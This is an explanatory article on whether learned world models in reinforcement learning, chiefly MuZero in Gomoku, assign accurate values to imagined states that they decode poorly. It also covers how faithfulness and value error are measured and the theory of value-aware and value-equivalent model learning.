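# Whether learned world models value correctly the states they do not represent faithfully

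## How a learned model assigns a value to an imagined state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Some agents also learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. The agent can use this model to imagine the results of a sequence of actions before it acts, or to train on imagined experience instead of real experience. In both cases, it estimates the value of each imagined state, meaning how well things will turn out from there, and prefers actions that lead to high values.

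The agent represents an imagined situation as an array of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers can train another network to decode that array into a game board or a screen image, and the result is often blurred or wrong. Yet the value computed from the same array is sometimes right. For example, the program MuZero kept giving correct values in the board game Gomoku for some moves after the game had ended. Researchers disagree about when to expect this and how far to rely on it, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they measure the faithfulness of states and the accuracy of values in different ways.

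### States, rewards and values

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. A new state follows, together with a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's way of choosing, written as a probability for each action in each state. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, use this standard frame (the Markov decision process) with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the later it comes. Write $u_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows the action at step t. The return from step t is the discounted sum of all later rewards, and the value function of a policy π gives the return to expect on average from a state s if the agent follows π from there on:

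$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \gamma^2 u_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ \pi\right]$$

A robot in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, can either step right or stay put. Entering C gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, every other step gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot always steps right, the value of B is 10 and the value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it instead tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to move or stay, it still reaches C eventually, but later on average, and the values drop to about 9.1 for B and 7.4 for A. A state's value depends on the policy, so an agent that changes its policy needs new values even if the environment stays the same.

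Board games are simpler because there is no discount and the only reward comes at the end (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The value of a position is therefore its expected result. If a player would win from a position 90% of the time and lose 10% of the time, its value for that player is 0.8.

### MuZero's three networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at superhuman strength, but its designers had to supply the rules as a simulator that computed the board after any move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the simulator with a learned model. MuZero matched AlphaZero in the three board games and set a new best average score across 57 Atari video games.

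The model consists of three networks. The notation below follows *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), which marks each hidden state with the number of imagined steps taken to reach it.

The representation network h takes the observation $o_t$, say the stones on a Gomoku board and whose turn it is, and computes a hidden state:

$$s_t = h(o_t)$$

The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and computes a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The superscript (1) means one imagined step:

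$$r^{(1)}_{t+1},\ s^{(1)}_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t)$$

The prediction network f takes any hidden state and computes a policy p (a first guess at the good moves) and a value v:

$$p_t,\ v_t = f(s_t)$$

To look further ahead, MuZero feeds the output of g back into g with another action, and it can repeat this for any number of steps. A state that comes straight from h is an encoded state. A state that has passed through g at least once, with no new observation, is an unrolled state, and $s^{(5)}_{t+5}$ is the state after five such passes. The same network f is applied to both kinds of state, and it has no input that indicates which kind it is given.

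In Go, the hidden state is a 19-by-19 grid, like the board, with 256 numbers at each point. The action is added as one more 19-by-19 layer, with a 1 where the new stone goes and 0 everywhere else. The function g receives only the hidden state and this layer, and it has no list of rules or test for whether the point was free.

### What the training rewards

MuZero learns from records of its own games. The training procedure picks a moment t in a recorded game, encodes the observation at that moment, and then unrolls the model K steps using the actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues always set K to 5. At each step the procedure compares the three predictions with what the record holds, and adds up the errors:

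$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^{p}\!\left(\pi_{t+k},\, p^{(k)}_{t+k}\right) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} l^{v}\!\left(z_{t+k},\, v^{(k)}_{t+k}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} l^{r}\!\left(u_{t+k},\, r^{(k)}_{t+k}\right) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here π is the policy that MuZero's search produced in the real position, z is the target for the value, and u is the reward the agent actually received. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. In board games, z is the final result of the game, and the value error is the squared difference, $(z - v)^2$. Atari games can run to 108,000 frames, so there z is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards plus the search's discounted estimate of all later rewards. Atari values are therefore trained partly on other value estimates.

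No term in the sum compares the hidden state with the true state of the game, the unrolled state $s^{(k)}_{t+k}$ with the encoded state $s_{t+k}$, or a predicted image with an observed one. Observations after time t enter the formula only indirectly, because the search that produced the policy targets started from them. Schrittwieser and colleagues left these comparisons out on purpose. They wanted the hidden state to be free to take whatever form best served the predictions, with no capacity spent on irrelevant detail. This design goal is called value equivalence.

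The hidden state may still encode the board. To predict good moves for five steps in Gomoku, a network needs to retain the positions of most stones, at least in contested areas. The loss does not reward retaining stones that affect neither the moves nor the result, and it does not specify how the other stones should be encoded.

### How the search uses the values

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of imagined action sequences from the encoded state of the present position. Each round of the search, or simulation, walks down the tree from the root, and at every node s it takes the action a with the highest score

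$$\mathrm{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + w(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,P(s,a)$$

where Q(s,a) is the average value found so far beyond that action, N(s,a) is the number of earlier visits to it, N(s) is the number of visits to all the actions at s together, and P(s,a) is the policy prior, the first guess that f supplies. The weight w(s) is 1.25 plus the logarithm of (N(s) + 19,653)/19,652, so it stays close to 1.25 in searches of ordinary size. An action thus gets attention if it has done well so far, or if f favours it and the search has seldom tried it. When the walk steps off the edge of the tree, MuZero applies g and f once each, adds the new node, and sends its value back up the path together with any rewards predicted on the way. Each average on the path then takes in the new figure G:

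$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + G}{N+1}$$

If three visits have averaged a value of 0.5 and the fourth returns 0.9, the new average is 0.6. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks its real move according to how often the search visited each action at the root.

The search rules out illegal moves only at the root, where it can consult the real game. Deeper in the tree, it can place a stone on an occupied point, or play on after somebody has won, because training treats a finished game as lasting forever. The search also looks further ahead than the five steps covered by the training loss. Guei and colleagues put the average depth of the tree in Go and Gomoku at about 15 for a search of 400 simulations. Many of the values that the search averages are therefore for kinds of states that no training target covered directly.

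### Models that learn by reconstructing

The main alternative trains the hidden state to reproduce what the agent sees. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, the best-known family of this kind. An encoder turns each image into a hidden state, a recurrent network predicts the next hidden state from the previous one and the action, and a decoder rebuilds the image. The loss has terms for the rebuilt image, the predicted reward and whether the episode continues. Another term pulls the predicted hidden state towards the one that the encoder computes from the real next image. MuZero's loss has neither this term nor the one for the rebuilt image.

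DreamerV3 also uses its values differently from MuZero. A separate network, the critic, learns values from imagined runs of 16 steps, each starting from a recorded situation. The critic's target at each step combines the predicted rewards with its own estimates for later steps. DreamerV3 does no search when it acts in the real environment, because a policy network trained on the same imagined runs picks the action directly. An error in an imagined state therefore affects DreamerV3 during training, whereas in MuZero it can also distort the search when the agent chooses an action.

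Reconstruction seems worthwhile for DreamerV3. An ablation on 14 tasks stopped either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the hidden state, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. That result concerns one architecture, and MuZero, which has a different one, does very well without reconstruction. *MuDreamer* (2024) keeps the Dreamer design but drops the pixel loss, which otherwise forces the hidden state to encode all information about the image, relevant or not.

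Both approaches are in use in 2025 and 2026, along with others. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 first learns to compress and rebuild video frames, then to predict the compressed frames. A value network is added only near the end of training, with the rest of the model frozen by default, so the value error does not shape the states that the value network takes as input, as it does in MuZero.

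Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) are another group of models. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes them as encoding the current state, predicting the encoding of the next one, and training on the distance between that prediction and the encoding of the actual next state. They need no decoder, and many, including *LeWorldModel* (2026), need no rewards. Planners that use these models commonly look for actions that bring the predicted encoding close to the encoding of a goal. In experiments reported in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), predicting encodings performed better than predicting raw inputs when observations were hard to predict.

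Models trained on images often fail to produce faithful ones. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five recent agents, including DreamerV3, whose models all train on some form of image loss. They froze the models and let an outside policy play Pong inside them. Balls vanished, reversed direction for no reason, or bounced wrongly off the paddle. A new policy trained from scratch inside the frozen model of DIAMOND, one of the five agents, scored −9.6 in the real game, where the original agent had scored 19.7 (scores range from −21 to 21). Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop appeared in all five agents. A reconstruction term in the loss therefore does not guarantee that a given imagined state is faithful, so its faithfulness has to be tested.

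### Three tests of a faithful state

Researchers mean at least three things when they ask whether a hidden state represents the real situation.

The picture test runs the state through a decoder d and compares the result with the true observation. Guei and colleagues did this for MuZero in Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. Plain MuZero has no decoder, so they trained one together with the rest of the model and added its error to the loss, with a weight of 1 in board games and 25 in Atari. Playing strength changed little. Over 200 games of Gomoku, the version with a decoder rated 49 Elo points higher than the version without (Elo is the rating system used in chess), and Pong scores went from 20.07 to 19.65. But the decoder's error gave these models a training signal for keeping the board in the hidden state, which the original MuZero lacks.

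A decoded image can be wrong because the state has lost information or because the decoder reads it out poorly. Guei and colleagues therefore also decoded states that came straight from the encoder, without using the dynamics network. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball in these states too, so a ball missing from the image of an unrolled state is not evidence that the dynamics network lost it.

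The distance test compares the unrolled state $s^{(k)}_{t+k}$ directly with the encoded state $s_{t+k}$, which h computes from the real observation, so it does not need the decoder. Guei and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrays point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This measure treats all directions alike, but f may not. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and f computed the value from the first alone. The states (1, 0) and (1, 3) would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 but exactly the same value. The states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0) would have a cosine similarity of 1 but could have different values.

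The information test checks whether the hidden state contains a particular fact, such as whether Black has five in a row. Researchers train a small separate network, called a probe, to extract that fact from the hidden state, then test it on new cases. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the fact, but f may not use it.

A state that passes the picture test on some detail also passes the information test on it. For example, if the decoder correctly draws a stone whose place varies from game to game, the stone's position must be recoverable from the state. A state can pass the information test and still fail the picture test, and a large distance doesn't prove that the picture is bad or that information was lost.

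### Three yardsticks for an accurate value

The value needs a standard of its own, and again the literature uses more than one.

The **outcome error** compares the value with what happened, for instance $(v - z)^2$, where z is the result of the game. This is the standard that matters to somebody who wants to win, but it is noisy. If a position is even and the game has no draws, the right value is 0, yet the squared error is always 1 because the result is either +1 or −1.

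The **drift error** compares the value of the unrolled state with the network's own value for the encoded state, $(v^{(k)}_t - v_t)^2$. Guei and colleagues use it for most of their curves. It isolates the error introduced by imagining the state, because the same f produces both values, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since the two values can be equal and both wrong.

The **reward-sum error** does not involve the value output of f at all. He and colleagues take a sequence of h actions, add up the discounted rewards that the model predicts for it, and compare the total with the rewards that the real environment pays:

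$$\left|\ \sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k}\;-\;\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}r^{(k)}_{t+k}\ \right|$$

To assess a whole policy, He and colleagues average the errors over the action sequences that the policy would produce. They take the absolute value only after averaging, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. They call the result a value prediction error, which is accurate if "value" means the return over a fixed horizon. But it measures how well the dynamics network predicts rewards, not how accurate v is.

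One example shows how much the three errors can differ. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent will really earn 0, 0 and 1 points over the next three steps, then 4 more after that. The model predicts the first three rewards correctly, so the reward-sum error is zero. f gives a value of 2 to the imagined state at the third step, and the same value to the encoded state when the real third step arrives, so the drift error is also zero. But 4 points remain to be earned, so the outcome error is $(2-4)^2$ = 4, and an agent that trusted this value would badly underrate the line of play. If f instead gave the imagined state a value of 4 and still gave the encoded state 2, the outcome error would fall to zero, but the drift error would rise to 4 even though the estimate was now correct.

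For an imagined move after the end of a Gomoku game, only the outcome error is a usable measure of the value. The reward-sum error does not apply, because Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward term from the loss in board games, where no rewards come before the end. The drift error and the distance test both need an encoded state, which requires a real observation, and a position that the rules do not allow can never be observed. The outcome error is noisy in mid-game, but not after the game ends, because the result is already fixed.

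## The Gomoku result: correct values after the game has ended

Guei and colleagues (posted November 2024, revised July 2025, accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*) measured the outcome error for imagined moves after the end of Gomoku games. MuZero's values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end, although the boards decoded from those states were blurred. Further out, the values became very inaccurate. *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) describes the same experiments more briefly and covers 50 moves past the end, compared with 100 in the journal version.

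### The trained models

The study used a separate MuZero model for each of five games: 9 by 9 Go, a Gomoku variant called Outer-Open Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. According to *An algorithmic design and implementation of outer-open gomoku*, the variant was designed to keep the aim of five in a row, have a simple rule, and be fair to both players.

Guei and colleagues trained their models with *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), an open framework for comparing AlphaZero, MuZero and a later "Gumbel" variant of each. They chose Gumbel MuZero, which can learn from small searches. Their board-game models trained with 16 simulations per move, against 800 in the original MuZero, and their Atari models with 18. Each model went through 300 rounds of self-play and training, for a total of 60,000 training steps, on a machine with four graphics cards. As in the original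 MuZero, they unrolled the model five steps during training.

They added two terms to MuZero's own loss, written here as $L_\mu$:

$$L = L_\mu + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c$$

$L_d$ is the decoder's error, summed over the encoded state and the five unrolled states that follow it. $L_c$ is a state-consistency loss, which pulls each unrolled state towards the encoded state for the same moment. The Gomoku model had $\lambda_d = 1$ and $\lambda_c = 0$, so it learned to decode the board, but no loss term directly pulled its unrolled states towards the encoded ones. Guei and colleagues left the consistency term out of both board games because it made a negligible difference to the decoded boards in Go and required extra computation. The term made the decoded images much clearer in Breakout, and they kept it for the Atari games.

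When Guei and colleagues encoded positions from the Gomoku model's latest games and then decoded them, the stones appeared in the right places. Decoded positions from the first rounds of training, which differ from the model's later play, had several blurry stones that were not on the real board.

### A search tree with its boards decoded

Guei and colleagues ran a search from a Gomoku position and decoded the hidden states in its tree. They published ten nodes, each with the true board, the decoded board, the policy prior of the move leading to the node, and the value from Black's point of view.

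| Node | Imagined situation | Decoded board | Policy prior | Value for Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | the real position (root) | clear | none | 0.8491 |
| A | valid | clear | 0.1141 | 0.9621 |
| B | valid | clear | 0.6989 | 0.9921 |
| D | valid | clear | 0.9722 | 0.9531 |
| E | valid | clear | 0.8179 | 0.9708 |
| C | a stone on an occupied point | blurred | 0.0005 | 0.9130 |
| F | White makes five in a row after Black has won | blurred | 0.0068 | 0.9952 |
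| G | a move after Black has won | blurred | 0.0100 | 0.9921 |
| H | a move after Black has won | blurred | 0.0069 | 0.9945 |
| I | a move after Black has won | blurred | 0.0048 | 0.9950 |

Black is already well ahead at the root, where its value of 0.8491 corresponds to winning about 92% of the time if we ignore draws. At the other four valid nodes (A, B, D and E), the decoder still reconstructs the board accurately, and Black's value is even higher.

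At node C, a player puts a stone on an occupied point. The decoded board blurs, which Guei and colleagues take as a sign that the model is unfamiliar with such a state. Whether the blur also means that the hidden state no longer represents the position is a separate question. The search tried this move even though the network gave it a prior of only one in two thousand. Schrittwieser and colleagues expected such low priors because the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. They therefore thought MuZero could do without a list of legal moves below the root.

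Nodes F to I come after Black has won. Their priors, between 0.0048 and 0.0100, are higher than at C but show little preference for these moves. On the common 15-by-15 board, a uniform prior would give each of the 225 points about 0.0044, which is not far below these four values.

At node F, White completes a row of five after Black has already completed one. Anyone shown only the stones would have to work out which row came first. The network's value for Black is 0.9952, so it still predicts a Black win despite White's row. Either the hidden state retains the fact that Black won first, or White's late stone barely changed it. The decoded board is too blurred to tell which. At G, H and I the value stays between 0.9921 and 0.9950, higher than at the valid node E. Guei and colleagues conclude that the network remains confident of the result as the search goes deeper past the end of the game.

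One tree is weak evidence for that. Black was winning from the root onwards, so a network that drifted towards predicting a Black win in unfamiliar states would have produced much the same numbers.

### How much of the tree lies past the end

Guei and colleagues call states like F to I beyond-terminal states. These states cannot arise in AlphaZero's search, which stops a branch when the game ends and takes the result from the simulator. MuZero's search can continue past the end of the game, and it uses the network's own value before and after that point.

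Guei and colleagues measured what percentage of each search tree in Gomoku was beyond-terminal, using searches of 16, 50, 100, 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations from positions at various distances from the end of the game. The percentage was higher for larger searches and for positions closer to the end, particularly over the last five moves. According to them, the search has to go past the end of the game because there are fewer and fewer valid moves left to expand.

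A successful search quickly runs out of lines of play in which the game is still going on, even though the board is far from full. The Gomoku games usually last 30 to 40 moves, and even a small 13-by-13 board has 169 points. Suppose Black can win at once, and 60 out of 100 simulations pass through the winning move. The first of them adds the finished position to the tree, and each of the other 59 has to add a new beyond-terminal node below it. Since the search returns most often to moves with high values, finding a win fills the tree with states from after the game.

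The values after the game has ended matter because the search scores the winning move by averaging the values of all the states it reaches through that move. If the network gave the finished position a value of 1 but every later state a value of 0, the average for the winning move would drop to 0.5 after the second visit and 0.33 after the third, and the search would start selecting worse moves.

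Guei and colleagues also say that accurate values past the end of the game explain why MuZero keeps its playing strength despite such states. That is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to stop the search at finished positions, as AlphaZero does, and see whether the program plays better.

### Which invalid states have a correct value

The rules of Gomoku do not cover play after the game is over, so the "correct" value of a beyond-terminal state is a convention. Because MuZero's training treats a finished game as lasting forever (an absorbing state), Schrittwieser and colleagues expect the network to keep predicting the same value however far the search continues past the end. If Black has won, for example, the correct value for Black is still 1 a hundred moves later.

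No such convention covers node C, where a player puts a stone on an occupied point in the middle of the game. The stone could vanish and the turn pass, it could replace the stone underneath, or the player could lose immediately. Each of these gives a different next position and possibly a different value. A rule could settle the value, as it does in renju, a related game. *Go-moku family of games*, a survey from the International Computer Games Association, describes renju as a game in which Black loses by making certain forbidden patterns, such as a line of more than five stones. Such a move therefore has a value of −1 for Black. Gomoku has no comparable rule for a stone on an occupied point, so the 0.9130 at node C is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

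The same is true of any position the search reaches from C before someone wins. Placing a stone on an occupied point after the game has ended is just as illegal, but the result already stands, so the state has a correct value. Guei and colleagues' report of accurate values for invalid states can therefore only apply to states past the end of a game. Their count also covers only those states, so it doesn't show how much of a typical tree consists of states like C, where the network's value guides the search but is neither right nor wrong.

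### A hundred moves past the end

The main test covers many more games than the single tree. Guei and colleagues took 500 games from the latest part of the Gomoku model's training. For each game they encoded the opening position and then applied the dynamics network once for every move really played, up to the final move T, without ever showing the model the board again. From there they unrolled it another 100 steps. At each step k past the end they compared the value with the result z of that game and averaged the squared error over the games:

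$$\mathrm{MSE}(k) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{\text{games}}\left(v^{(T+k)}_{T+k} - z\right)^2$$

The values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, which Guei and colleagues call surprising. With further unrolling, they became "significantly inaccurate", according to the shorter account.

The games lasted 30 to 40 moves, so by the tenth step past the end the model had applied its dynamics network 40 to 50 times in a row, although training had only unrolled it for five steps. A real search is easier in this respect, because it starts from the actual board at every move and is much shallower on average. On the other hand, the model received every move of the real game as input, so it had all the information needed to work out who won, but it had to track the position for the whole game and then retain the result.

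How large is a large error here? Suppose first that Black won, so that z is 1. A value of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01. If Black lost instead, the same value gives $(0.9 + 1)^2 = 3.61$, which is 361 times as much. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh hundreds of good estimates. The plot that Guei and colleagues published marks its error axis at 0.1, 1 and 2, and it helps to translate these levels into games:

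| Average squared error | One way to get it | Another way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | every value is off by about 0.32 | 12 or 13 of the 500 games have the wrong winner at full confidence, the rest are perfect |
| 1 | every value is 0 | 125 games have the wrong winner at full confidence, the rest are perfect |
| 2 | every value is off by about 1.41 | 250 games have the wrong winner at full confidence, the rest are perfect |

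A network that gave every game a neutral value would have an error of 1, so any higher error is worse than having no value estimate at all. Picking the winner of each game at random, with complete certainty, would give an error of 2.

After the tenth step, the values might fade towards 0, which would weaken the search's preference for a win without reversing it. Or they might change sign in some games and stay correct in others, so that the search would sometimes reject a winning move. These two cases can't be distinguished from the average alone, but separate curves for the games Black won and the games White won would help.

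### What a trivial predictor would score

Guei and colleagues did not compare the network with any simpler way of producing a value. The simplest is a constant. Say that Black wins a share q of the games and there are no draws. The best constant value for Black is then 2q − 1, and its average squared error is

$$4q(1-q)$$

If the two sides win equally often, a constant prediction scores 1, and a network that scores 0.1 does far better. But basic Gomoku strongly favors the first player. ICGA reports that Victor Allis proved by computer search that the first player can always win. Even in a version that restricts Black's second move to make the game fairer, the first player wins 90 to 95% of games at a high level of play. A constant prediction would score between 0.36 and 0.19 in that version, and it would score 0.1 if Black won about 97% of games.

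Outer-Open Gomoku is supposed to be fair, so predicting the same value for every game would probably score badly. But whether the wins were evenly split depends on how this model played against itself, and Guei and colleagues do not report how many of the 500 games each side won. With that figure, a reader could calculate the score of a constant prediction and see how much better the network did.

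A second simple predictor would copy the value from the final position and never change it. If that value was right, the copy would still be right a hundred moves later, long after the network's values had become wrong. To pass this test, then, the network only has to keep the value it has already computed, without evaluating any new position after the game ends. It does this for about ten moves.

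In Gomoku, the value just before a certain win is practically the same as the value just after it, so a network could be correct after the game ends by carrying its last value forward. Success there therefore does not show that the model recognises the end of a game. In Pong, which gives rewards during play, there is nothing left to earn once the game is over, so the correct value is 0 whatever the score. A network that carried its last value forward would be wrong unless that value was already 0. To be reliably correct, it would have to detect that the game had ended. Guei and colleagues ran the test only in Gomoku, not in Go or their Atari games.

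The experiment also used a single trained network, with a small search and a decoder that shaped its hidden states. A larger network, or a second one trained the same way, might keep its values correct for three moves past the end of the game, or for thirty. The games came from the model's own recent play, which is the most favourable case.

Guei and colleagues also do not specify how they chose the hundred moves after the end of the game, and the number ten may depend on that choice. The moves could have been random or picked by the network's own policy, and they could have landed on empty or occupied points. A long run of stones on empty points would eventually create new rows of five for both sides, as at node F, while stones on occupied points would require the dynamics network to predict a transition that never occurred in any game.

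## The view that a model need only preserve value

MuZero's values in Gomoku stayed correct for about ten moves after the end of the game, although the decoded boards were blurred. This would not surprise some researchers, who argue that an agent uses its model to compare plans by their values, so a modelling error that leaves the values unchanged does not affect which plan it chooses. Training a network to avoid such errors can even do harm, because it uses capacity that the network needs to avoid errors that do change the values.

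### Value-aware model learning

In 2017 Farahmand and colleagues turned this idea into a training loss, which they called value-aware model learning. Models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed next states as probable as possible under the model. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the value-aware loss instead penalises a wrong prediction according to how much it changes the output of a value function.

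In an example game, a player stands in a hall and can press a button that sends her to room G or room E with equal chance. The button never leads to a third room, H. In each room, her next move collects a prize and ends the run. The prizes are 1 in G, 0 in E and 0.5 in H, so these are also the values of the rooms.

Suppose a model predicts that the button always leads to H. Maximum likelihood would reject this model because it gives zero probability to every outcome that a press actually produces. But the expected value after a press is 0.5 in both the game (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) and the model, so the value-aware loss is zero.

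The trouble is that nobody knows the right value function while the model is still learning. Farahmand and colleagues therefore used a whole class $\mathcal{V}$ of candidate value functions and took the worst error over the class. If P is the true distribution of the next state and $\hat P$ the model's, the error for a state s and an action a is

$$\mathcal{E}(s,a) = \sup_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \left|\ \sum_{s'} \left(\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right) V(s')\ \right|$$

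where sup means the largest value that any V in the class can produce. Suppose the class also contains the values for a version of the game in which G's prize is 4. The expected value of a press is then 2 in the game but still 0.5 in the model, so the error is 1.5. In 2018 Farahmand replaced the worst case with the agent's current value estimate, which the agent updates in turn with the model. This iterative version is more lenient. It would accept the model that always leads to H for as long as G's prize stayed at 1.

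*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the aim as a model that is wrong only in ways that do not matter for value. Which errors are allowed depends on the class $\mathcal{V}$ of value functions. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) showed that minimising the value-aware loss amounts to minimising the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this result concerns classes of Lipschitz functions, whose values change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two states. With such a broad class, the value-aware loss measures how far the predicted states are from the real ones, much as a loss for faithful modelling would. The remaining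 difference is that the distance can be chosen to treat two states as close if confusing them hardly affects the value.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which models are good enough for planning. Their definition rests on the Bellman operator of a policy π. This operator takes any function v that assigns a number to each state, and returns a new function that looks one step ahead:

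$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

Here A is the action that π takes in s, r(s,A) is the reward for it, and S' is the next state. Applying the operator over and over leads to the value function of π, whatever v one starts from. A model has an operator of its own, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

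$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

With a discount of 0.9 and a policy that always presses the button, the update for the hall is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in both the game and the model. Changing the prizes may or may not break this agreement:

| Prizes in G, E and H | Update in the game | Update in the model that always leads to H |
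|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4, 0, 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.45 |

Suppose the player could also take 0.8 in cash and leave. With the original prizes, a player who relies on the model would correctly take the cash. With a prize of 4 in G, the player would still take the cash, even though pressing the button is now worth more than twice as much.

The argument for value equivalence is mainly about capacity. Grimm and colleagues point out that all value-equivalent models work equally well for planning with the chosen policies and functions, so a designer can pick whichever is easiest to represent or learn. They also prove that maximum likelihood can select a model that is not value-equivalent. Even if a small network could represent a value-equivalent model exactly, the most likely model may be a different one that trades off accuracy across everything there is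 to predict.

They tested this on three small tasks: navigating four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. For each task, they gathered data with random actions, trained models of limited capacity in both ways, planned with each model, and ran the resulting policy in the real task. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

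*Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to Atari games and simulated robots. It trained imagined states to give the same action values as the corresponding real states, and reported the best results at the time among methods without search. An earlier method that matched the states gave values that deviated consistently from the true ones. But Yue and colleagues kept the state-matching loss alongside their own, because early in training the value estimates were too inaccurate to be of much use in training the model. Their results therefore support adding a value loss more strongly than they support removing the state-matching loss.

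### How policies and functions narrow the choice

In the button game, the first set of prizes rules out little. Suppose a model sends the player to H with probability h and splits the remaining probability equally between G and E. The true game has h = 0 and the model above has h = 1. Every model in between also gives an expected value of 0.5, and no model outside this family does.

With a prize of 4 in G, the expected value becomes

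$$4 \cdot \frac{1-h}{2} + 0.5\,h = 2 - 1.5\,h$$

which equals the true value of 2 only if h = 0. The second set of prizes therefore excludes every wrong prediction about the button. Doubling all three prizes would have excluded none. Grimm and colleagues prove the general rule: a new function narrows the choice only if it is not a weighted sum of functions already in the set.

They also give a bound on how fast the choice narrows. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions and known rewards, m independent policies and k independent functions leave a set of models whose dimension (roughly, how many numbers remain free) is at most

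$$|S|\,\left(|S||A| - mk\right)$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, the unrestricted transition probabilities have 360 free numbers. Four independent policies and five functions leave at most 200, and the same policies with ten functions leave only the true probabilities. With a single policy, the bound is 300 even with ten functions, because one policy does not determine the effect of each action separately.

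This is a problem for the view. If a planner needs a model to be value-equivalent for enough policies and functions, the model has to be perfect, so preserving only value doesn't make it any simpler.

### Proper value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, reply that the original condition asks for too much. Most functions of the state are not the value function of any policy, so a planner can do without correct updates for them. Proper value equivalence requires only that each policy in Π has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

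$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

Several models generally satisfy proper value equivalence, even if the policy set Π contains every possible policy. Suppose a television in the environment shows random static that has no effect on reward. The original value equivalence condition, applied to all functions, requires the model to model the static correctly, but proper value equivalence never does. Yet Grimm and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in a properly value-equivalent model is also optimal in the environment, provided that Π contains at least all deterministic policies.

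They also examined one of these models, trained on a small version of the four-rooms task. Its transitions were often diagonal, which the environment does not permit, but the errors balanced out so that every policy kept its correct value. As in the button game, the guarantee covers only one reward function.

How close does MuZero come to this standard? Grimm and colleagues derive an inequality for the value and reward parts of its loss, written $\ell^\mu$:

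$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \rVert^2 \ \le\ C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell^\mu\right]$$

The left side is the squared error of the model's K-step lookahead under π, the behaviour policy that produced the data. The derivation treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's own, uses squared errors throughout, and assumes that value errors are not much larger in rarely visited states.

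A low loss therefore limits the error, but the limit can be loose. With a discount of 0.99, five imagined steps and ten real rewards in the value target, the formula gives a C of about 490 even if the last assumption holds as well as it can. A loss of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the squared error is below 4.9.

The more serious gap is that the inequality covers a single policy, while the proof about optimal planning requires all deterministic policies. If Π leaves out the only optimal policy, the model can undervalue it and the planner may never find it. MuZero uses search to find something better than its current behaviour. Grimm and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2020, suggesting that MuZero covers many policies and functions, and that this might explain its strength.

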